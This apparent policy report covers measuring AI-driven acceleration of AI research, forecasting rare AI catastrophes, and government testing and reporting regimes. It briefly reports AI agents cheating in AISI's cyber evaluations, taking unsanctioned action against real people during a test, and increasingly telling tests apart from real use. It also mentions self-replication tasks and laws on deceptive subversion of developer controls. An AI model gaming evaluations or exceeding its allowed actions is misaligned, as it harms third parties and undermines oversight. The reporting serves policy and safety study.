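Each company's scores followed one fairly straight line before its break and a line about twice as steep afterwards. If Anthropic's break were a second acceleration for the industry, the best models would now be improving at about four times the original pace, but they are not. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's break may be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which may have reached Anthropic later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's break to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were too weak to help much.

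This explanation fits METR's finding that the speed-up is only 1.4-fold when other companies' models are included. If Anthropic was partly catching up with OpenAI, its progress should speed up more than the industry's. OpenAI also kept improving at the faster pace after 2024, so the fact that Anthropic's faster pace has lasted is not enough to show that AI is sustaining it.

This account has two difficulties. First, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 10 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with nearly the same loss. Anthropic was evidently making large gains after pretraining well before its break, so nostalgebraist's explanation requires a further, much larger increase in reinforcement learning in late 2025. Second, METR had Anthropic's data on the compute used for reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. That is some evidence against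 the explanation, although outsiders can't examine METR's reasoning.

The cause of OpenAI's speed-up is not fully settled either. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months of 2024, developers began to use more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computing power to answer each question. The effects of these changes are hard to separate, and Anthropic may not have adopted all of them at the same time.

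Like nostalgebraist, METR thinks causes other than AI were important in late 2025. They differ mainly about why progress was still fast in autumn 2026 and what will happen next. Reinforcement learning cannot keep taking a larger share of training compute forever, and dprkay thinks the share is already very high and may be impossible to double again. If the growing share explains the break, Anthropic's pace should stop rising and may eventually fall. A strong feedback loop would make the pace rise further.

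It could take more than a year to see which is right. Suppose Anthropic's index keeps rising by 29 points a year without feedback. With feedback as strong as in the earlier example, the first 14.5 points take six months, and each later 14.5 points take 20% less time than the 14.5 before. After one year, the index would have gained about 33 points instead of 29, a difference smaller than the usual uncertainty about one model. After two years, it would have gained about 105 points instead of 58, if it hit no limit.

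The index might also hide a growing acceleration. dprkay points out that benchmark developers respond to new models and companies train models with benchmarks in mind. Either could make scores rise in a straighter line than the underlying ability does.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Companies already have records that could largely distinguish a feedback loop from a one-time jump before the trend does. The most useful records cover the compute used for each model, when staff began using new models, and progress at fixed compute. The table shows what to expect under each explanation.

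| Explanation | Compute used | Timing of the speed-up | Progress at fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | Need not grow faster | Follows internal use of better AI | Keeps getting faster |
| Delayed work | May rise when the delayed models are trained | Follows the end of the delay | Steady in internal experiments, sudden in released models |
| Larger training runs | Grows faster | Follows new chips or a bigger budget | Little change |
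| Large-scale reinforcement learning | Rises sharply after pretraining | Follows the new training method | Rises while the method is new |
| Measurement artefact | Unrelated | Follows a change in the test, the tokens or the training data | Changes on one test but not on others |

#### Compute used

A useful record would list the compute used for each model's pretraining and reinforcement learning separately, because a company can move chips from one to the other while holding total compute constant. It would also list the compute used for experiments. Otherwise, an analyst might credit AI systems doing research with progress that came from running ten times as many experiments.

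According to Faisal, Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, far less than outsiders had estimated. This fits METR's conclusion that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. But the disclosure gives only an upper limit for each model, and an analyst needs the amounts from several years to calculate growth.

#### Dates of internal deployment

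If AI speeds up research, the effect should begin when researchers start using a better model, which may be months before its release. Anthropic's chart of code written per person gives separate dates for internal access to Mythos Preview and its public release. With both dates for every model at every leading company, analysts could check whether progress tends to speed up after staff get better tools.

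The delay between use and results complicates this test. Researchers need time to learn how to use a new model, and their discoveries affect capability only after the company has trained another model. dprkay guesses that better pretraining methods take three to six months to show up in results.

By that estimate, any AI responsible for the February 2026 break in OpenAI's loss must have been in use between August and November 2025. AI contributed much less to research then than it did a year later. At Anthropic, Claude led less than 1% of the measured research tasks even in February 2026. AI is therefore unlikely to have been the main reason OpenAI's break began, but it could have contributed more to the improvements later in 2026.

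A company could also run an experiment, for instance by giving a new model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams two months before the rest. The difference in output between the two groups would be better evidence of the model's effect than a survey. It would probably underestimate the effect, since the other teams would soon use the early teams' discoveries.

#### Progress at fixed compute

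The most direct evidence would come from training a model of the same size with the same compute every few months, using the best methods and data available each time. Any improvement would have to come from research. If the yearly gain kept increasing after AI began doing much of the research, and staff and experiment compute had grown no faster than usual, a feedback loop would be the most likely explanation.

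Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, did something similar with public methods from 2019 to 2025. For each year, they chose a published training recipe and a public data set, then trained small models with different combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss is not comparable between models trained on different data.

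At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model designs and training methods reduced it 3.7-fold. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they reduced it about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. If a company found that a rate like this had doubled in 2026 and was still rising, the case for a feedback loop would be much stronger.

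Greenblatt has suggested that AI researchers could speed up this work on data considerably, because many past improvements came from trying different data sets and measuring the results. But if progress comes mainly from better data, a shortage of new data could stop a feedback loop. Companies supplement human writing with text written by AI, but Patel and Han did not test how well this works.

Tests on small models have limits as well. Patel and Han trained models with less than a millionth of the compute of the largest ones, and data quality may matter less for large models, which can learn from much more text. Many improvements in model design have mainly made it possible to train larger models without failures, and experiments on small models miss that benefit. Their study also covers only pretraining. A company would need to test reinforcement learning separately, with the same starting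 model and the same compute each time, to find out whether Anthropic's acceleration came from AI-driven research or from more reinforcement learning.

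## Estimating the odds of rare events

Confirming a feedback loop could take more than a year, so governments have to plan with estimates of how likely one is and how much harm it might do. An insurer can calculate the risk of a house fire from millions of past cases, but AI forecasters have no clear precedent for either estimate. They have to look for similar events in history, ask experts, or model how the event would come about.

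### Past technologies as a guide

A reference class is a set of past cases that resemble the event in question. The share of those cases in which the event happened, called the base rate, is a starting estimate of its probability.

In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), the research group AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends to find out how often progress jumps. It found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. One was the atomic bomb, which abruptly raised the energy that a given weight of explosive could release.

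AI Impacts' count of ten events in 37 trends does not imply a 27% chance of a jump in AI. The group investigated many of the trends because someone had suggested they contained a jump, and some of them cover centuries, while governments want to know about the next few years. The count also gives little guidance on lasting accelerations.

For an event that has never happened, forecasters can use Laplace's rule of succession:

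chance of the event next year = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

where *n* is the number of years observed and *k* is the number of those years in which the event happened. AI has never caused a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity. Counting from 1956, when AI became a research field, to 2025 gives 70 years and a chance of 1/72, or 1.4%. Counting from 2010 gives 16 years and a chance of 1/18, or 5.6%. The fourfold difference comes entirely from the starting date, and neither figure uses any knowledge of how AI works.

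### The survey on a threefold acceleration

Forecasting tournaments ask many people the same questions and score their answers. Superforecasters are people who have done exceptionally well in them, for example by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research showing that superforecasters stayed accurate for several years, though the questions were about geopolitics.

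METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts about a threefold acceleration of AI progress. METR published the results in August 2025 in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. The survey measured progress by effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

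For the main question, participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If it had grown tenfold a year in those six years, for example, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years.

Eight experts and ten superforecasters took part. The experts had either done technical research on AI or forecast its progress, and one had a doctorate in computer science. Participants also gave estimates assuming that certain advances in AI research had already happened.

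| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI beats people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Above 50% | Some remained much more sceptical |

If AI systems succeeded on the month-long projects, most of the disagreement would disappear, almost entirely because superforecasters would raise their estimate. Success on RE-Bench would change few estimates because many participants already expected it by 2027. METR later found that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, but this does not settle the main question because the threshold is a threefold increase and METR used a capability index instead of effective compute.

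The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling of global energy use in a single year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The groups would still disagree even if there were a tenfold acceleration. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters thought physical barriers and human intervention would limit its effects.

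The medians could easily have been different, because there were only 18 participants and their estimates sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude. Some participants also seem to have misunderstood the definition of effective compute.

### A larger panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the regular survey that Cotra recommended. In the ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked experts about the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In the survey's slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median estimates.

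| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk because it gives society less time to adapt. Some thought that smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a much deadlier one could happen.

Experts and superforecasters considered a smaller disaster much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened, was equally likely to come before or after the end of 2035. For the experts, that implies a chance of about 31% by the end of 2035.

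The eighth round, in April and May, covered AGI, defined as affordable AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in their jobs. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, which implies only a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%).

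### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, gives much earlier dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this milestone soonest, had previously given even odds of it arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

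Their main evidence was METR's review of Anthropic, which implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They then estimated the arrival date in several ways.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
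| Extend staff estimates of how much AI raises their output | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's effect on research per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model runs that match a 1.7-fold effect | February 2027 |

The last method models how AI research turns into better AI with a set of equations. Nobody knows the right parameter values, so a computer runs the model many times with different ones. The group discarded the runs that conflicted with METR's estimate and took the median date of the rest. The median date moved later when they also required runs to show a 1.2-fold effect in May, because that implies slower growth.

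Discarding runs is a reasonable way to use new evidence, but the remaining runs used values that had looked very unlikely beforehand. A model that needs such unusual values may have the wrong equations, which better values would not fix. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had failed but reached no strong conclusion. The five methods also share evidence, much of it from Anthropic, so if METR overestimated AI's contribution, several of the dates would move later together.

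The forecasting group Sentinel moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) linked the new warnings about superintelligence to a possible feedback loop. If Sentinel relied on the same review of Anthropic as the AI Futures Project, its revision adds little evidence beyond the Project's own revision.

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates for AGI have moved both earlier and later. When the group published its scenario, its most likely year for AGI was 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. By November, they thought AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario. Changing a forecast in response to evidence is good practice, but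 swings this large show how much the dates depend on the latest measurement.

### Powerful AI and its effects on society

On the day of the AI Futures Project's revision, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change would limit the pace of AI's effects more than AI's abilities would. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They want institutions to look for safe ways to shorten such delays.

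They expect AI to keep improving quickly, so part of their disagreement with the AI Futures Project is about how soon it will be widely used. AI able to do all office work could exist in 2027 while most offices still used it for only a few tasks. A single probability for "transformative AI" would not distinguish between AI having this ability and offices widely using it.

The other part concerns AI research. Kapoor and colleagues take recursive self-improvement seriously, but they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models. If reviewers began to accept the papers, Kapoor and colleagues would lose one of their main reasons for doubting forecasts of explosive progress.

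### How accurate past forecasts were

In a survey at the end of 2024, 421 people predicted AI progress in 2025. Most were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table shows some of the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Measure | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
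|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

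The forecasts for benchmarks were fairly good, with one large underestimate. Forecasters did worse on events outside the tests, overestimating public concern and greatly underestimating revenue. OpenAI also raised its rating of the risk that its models could help someone create biological and similar weapons. Forecasters had given this only a 30% chance.

Other groups have underestimated progress on benchmarks by more. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had together solved three, so the advance was smaller than it looked.

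In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had underestimated that progress the most, and AI experts less so. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent predictions about AI's effects on the world that had come due by September 2026, and only one was correct. The failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Another failed prediction, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, came true at Anthropic about a year late. The site chooses the "loudest" predictions, so its list doesn't measure how often forecasters in general overestimate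 AI.

These results justify some scepticism when a forecaster expects benchmark progress to slow sharply, but not raising every estimate of catastrophe, because whether progress will be rapid is a separate question from whether its worst effects will occur.

### Why rare forecasts are hard to score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they consider 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. This is easy to check for common events. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million forecasts. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some high-stakes areas.

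Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 2% chance each year and another gives it 10%. If the years are independent, the chance of no disaster in ten years is

- 0.98¹⁰ = 82% if the true risk is 2%;
- 0.90¹⁰ = 35% if the true risk is 10%.

Ten quiet years are therefore only 2.3 times as likely under the lower estimate. An official who initially considered the two forecasters equally credible should now give the first a 70% chance of being right. Reaching 95% would take about 35 quiet years. A single disaster in the ten years would favour the second forecaster by about the same factor.

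Scoring rules cannot make up for the lack of evidence about rare events. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. If one forecaster puts the annual risk at 2% and another puts it at 10%, their total scores after ten years without an event are 0.004 and 0.1. Even if the true annual risk is 10%, there is a 35% chance that no event happens in the decade and the forecaster who said 2% gets the better score.

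More questions would help if they were independent. With 100 independent questions, the chance that none of the events happens is 13% if each has a 2% risk, but only about 0.003% if each has a 10% risk. Questions about AI disasters are rarely independent, because one sudden advance could cause many of the disasters together.

Judging forecasters only on events that happened can also mislead. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that, in an earlier tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later occurred, while experts gave 24.6%. These figures suggest that the experts were closer on those advances. But a forecaster who gave every advance a 90% chance would have looked better still, so a fair comparison must also include advances that did not occur.

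AI systems can now produce forecasts cheaply. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters in a summer 2026 tournament, but by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. The Forecasting Research Institute has started a dashboard of AI models' estimates of catastrophic risks. The dashboard can quickly show changes in these estimates, but a good record on ordinary questions does not establish that a model's estimates of catastrophic risks are accurate.

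### Linking an early sign to a later event

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens first. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. In AI, the first event can be an indicator that people will observe within a year or two. The estimates have to satisfy

P(E) = P(E if I) × P(I) + P(E if not I) × (1 − P(I))

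where *E* is the later event, *I* is the indicator and *P* means probability.

The superforecasters in the METR survey gave a threefold acceleration an 8% chance, or 18% if AI could beat people at month-long research projects. If they thought AI had a 30% chance of beating people at these projects, that scenario would account for 5.4 of the 8 percentage points (0.3 × 18), and the chance of a threefold acceleration without it would be 2.6/0.7, or about 3.7%. Officials would then know in advance how much to change their estimate if AI succeeded or failed at these projects.

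The formula can also reveal inconsistent answers. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that LEAP's experts put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Combined with their estimates of the risk under slow and rapid progress, these figures imply that the chance of rapid progress is 24% and 25%, respectively. In an earlier round, experts had put it at 23%, according to AIGazine. This is only a rough check, because the panel also uses a moderate-progress scenario and medians need not satisfy the formula.

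A conditional forecast estimates how likely one event is if another happens first, but it does not show that the first event causes the second. Experts may expect rapid progress mostly if companies are racing and safety rules are weak, and those conditions could also raise the risk. Slowing progress might then reduce the risk by less than the difference between the forecasts for rapid and slow progress. Researchers also cannot score a conditional forecast if the first event never happens.

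Accuracy on early questions does not always predict accuracy on later ones. In the survey about 2025, people who expected machines to outperform workers at every job by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. Both groups could predict similar benchmark scores and still disagree about what would follow from them. A better test would use an indicator on which the groups expect different results, such as whether expert reviewers will accept research papers written by AI agents.

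## How governments gather evidence

Forecasters work mostly from public data, but governments can get more direct information about the models. They run their own tests, require companies to report certain events, negotiate voluntary commitments and ask experts to review the research. Testing gives the most detailed evidence, but only about models that testers can access.

### Government testing

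#### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to test advanced models for threats to national security and public safety. For two years AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI published its first analysis of trends in December 2025, after testing more than 30 systems.

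The table shows the main changes reported in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The cyber tasks include finding weaknesses in a computer system.

| Indicator | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of cyber task that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour |
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% |
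| Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Success on simplified self-replication tasks | 5% (2023) | 60% |
| Score on open-ended biology questions | 40% below experts (2022) | 60% above experts |

The biologists who set the expert standard answered only 38% of the questions correctly, so a score 60% higher than theirs is about 61%. A good score does not show that a model would help someone in a laboratory, so AISI also ran experiments with people. The odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

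The self-replication tasks are simplified versions of what a model would have to do to copy itself to other computers. The increase shows what models can do when testers ask them to, and AISI found no evidence of models trying this spontaneously.

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) cyber tests come closest to an early warning of a capability jump. AISI uses METR's method to estimate a time horizon for cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The time horizon grows 2.8-fold a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. The new estimate barely depended on any single model, since leaving one out gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

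In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded even the faster trend, with some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen since it began testing. AISI could not tell whether these jumps were an isolated break from the trend or the start of an even faster one.

AISI's tests have become too easy for some models. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. By comparison, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

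AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, because without a limit the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. It acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do. The limit probably also makes progress look slower than it is, because recent models gain the most from larger budgets.

For a harder test, AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to attack in many steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one range in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. An earlier version had done worse in AISI's tests. A government that tests each model only once could therefore miss a substantial improvement. The ranges have no active defences, and the model starts with access to the network, so success does not mean that it could break into a well-protected company.

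Testing has become harder to do safely. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It later disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. AISI has since changed the security of its test environment and says more work remains.

#### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

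The American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

Under the new agreements, CAISI can evaluate models before and after their public release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* adds that developers may provide versions with reduced safeguards or none. These versions are useful because evaluators cannot tell from a refusal whether a model could have carried out a dangerous request.

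CAISI and AISI sometimes evaluate models together. In late 2024, AISI and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026, the two bodies published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it was less capable at cyber tasks than the leading closed American models. An evaluation of a single model does not show how fast models are improving.

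An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a wider, voluntary framework for federal testing. It encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days. Newsday reports that Trump had postponed signing a similar policy because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead.

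The government did not publish the framework that supports the order. In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Trump to release it. While it is confidential, outsiders cannot judge which abilities the government tests for or which results it would consider worrying.

### What companies must report

Reporting laws can reach companies that would not volunteer information. The table compares the four main instruments as they stand in December 2026.

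| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since August 2025, with enforcement due from August 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Similar to California | Modelled on California and New York |
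| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours in the bill that legislators passed |
| Models used only inside a company | Largely outside the Act | Regular summaries of the company's risk assessments | Probably similar to California | Probably similar to California |

#### The European Union

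The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The Commission can therefore learn about a large training run before the model is finished.

The Code of Practice explains how companies can comply with the Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI company staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show its compliance by other means and may receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

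Signatories to the Code must assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They send the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model's risks. They should also let independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already known to be safe. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 working days of access before release, about as long as the American framework's 30 calendar days.

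Serious incidents have separate deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's parameters. It has ten days to report a death and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. If the problem continues, the company must send an update at least every four weeks.

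The Act covers internal models poorly because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A model could speed up its developer's research for six months and fall outside most of the Act's duties, even though it is the kind of model that officials looking for a feedback loop would most want to know about.

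#### California, New York and Illinois

California's law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This requirement comes closest, of the duties Kodama and Chen describe, to providing early warning of a feedback loop.

The state still receives only the company's own summary and not the underlying data, so a regulator cannot check whether the company chose suitable tests. Quarterly summaries are also infrequent given the current pace of progress. If the time horizon AISI measures doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by more than half between summaries.

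The law's incident reports cover catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries from loss of control, and deaths or injuries resulting from theft of a model's parameters. They also cover a model deceptively subverting its developer's controls, except in tests designed to provoke such behaviour. Such deception could be an important weak signal of a capability jump, but capability can also jump without causing any incident.

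The public will see little of this evidence. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), an American law firm, notes that incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The state can share them with its legislature, its governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and security, and companies may report more candidly if competitors cannot read their reports. But it also prevents independent analysts from combining reports to look for a trend.

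Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company that breaks its framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects staff who work on risk if they report a serious danger to the authorities, so officials can get information without relying on management.

New York's RAISE Act will require faster incident reports and more detailed frameworks than California's law. Kodama and Chen consider the two laws otherwise quite similar.

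In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the first state law to require an annual audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). An auditor could check whether a company's reports match its internal records, while the other state laws largely rely on companies to report accurately.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that disclosures to the state and whistleblower protections start on 1 January 2027, while the audits and the frameworks for large developers start a year later. The 72-hour deadline comes from *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*, which describes the bill before the governor signed it. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Latham & Watkins notes that only the state's attorney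 general can enforce the law.

Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three similar laws amount to a national standard, because leading developers operate in all three states. But each state receives its own reports. The federal government has no equivalent law, although members of Congress have proposed several. In 2025 the federal government revoked an order that had required developers to report models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

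### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has preferred to negotiate with companies. On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The administration calls all AI "super intelligence".

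The accord had no dates until December, when the companies met a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company then agreed to do.

| What each company agreed to | Due by |
|---|---|
| A safety-monitoring team made up of its own staff | End of December 2026 |
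| A contract with an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical controls on its models | End of December 2026 |
| Basic company standards for these controls | End of January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members, if possible | End of January 2027 |

None of the deadlines has passed, so it is too early to judge compliance. The companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The board meeting is only a goal. None of the five commitments covers sending capability scores or audit results to the government, so officials may learn little about the pace of progress unless the companies choose to tell them.

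Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start that the whole industry could agree on and said it would not be the only step companies took. In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), he describes several layers of oversight: internal reviews, outside auditors and evaluators, and boards that independently read the auditors' reports. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance defended the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them.

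Voluntary agreements are quicker to put in place than laws and easier to revise as the technology changes, but they can leave gaps in which companies are covered. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five companies whose testing agreements CAISI had announced by May.

### Foresight and expert reviews

Governments also need to combine these scattered results. The OECD does this partly through its AI Capability Indicators, which it published in a trial version in June 2025. It uses them to rate AI in nine areas, from language to robotics, on five levels, where level 5 corresponds to the full range of human ability. The OECD placed the best systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 in every area.

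The indicators cover much more than software and mathematics, so they could show whether progress is broad or confined to tasks whose results computers can check. But their five-level scale is too coarse to reveal a trend break. An area might stay at level 3 through years of rapid progress and then reach level 4 in a single revision.

The OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues bases its four scenarios for 2030 on evidence from before AISI shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks. Officials who use the scenarios should therefore check which ones newer measurements still support.

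The *International AI Safety Report* reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and AISI coordinated the interim edition of May 2024. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The team also published shorter updates in October and November 2025, because AI was changing too quickly for an annual report to keep up.

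A review like this gives governments, including those that cannot test models themselves, a shared account of the evidence. It can also identify problems that affect every testing body. The 2026 edition, for example, warned that tests before release could miss dangerous abilities because models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use. But the review depends on what other people have measured and published, and its latest full edition came out two months before the jumps in cyber capability of April 2026.

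### How the channels compare

The last column of the table estimates how soon each channel would reveal a jump in a model that a company had just finished.

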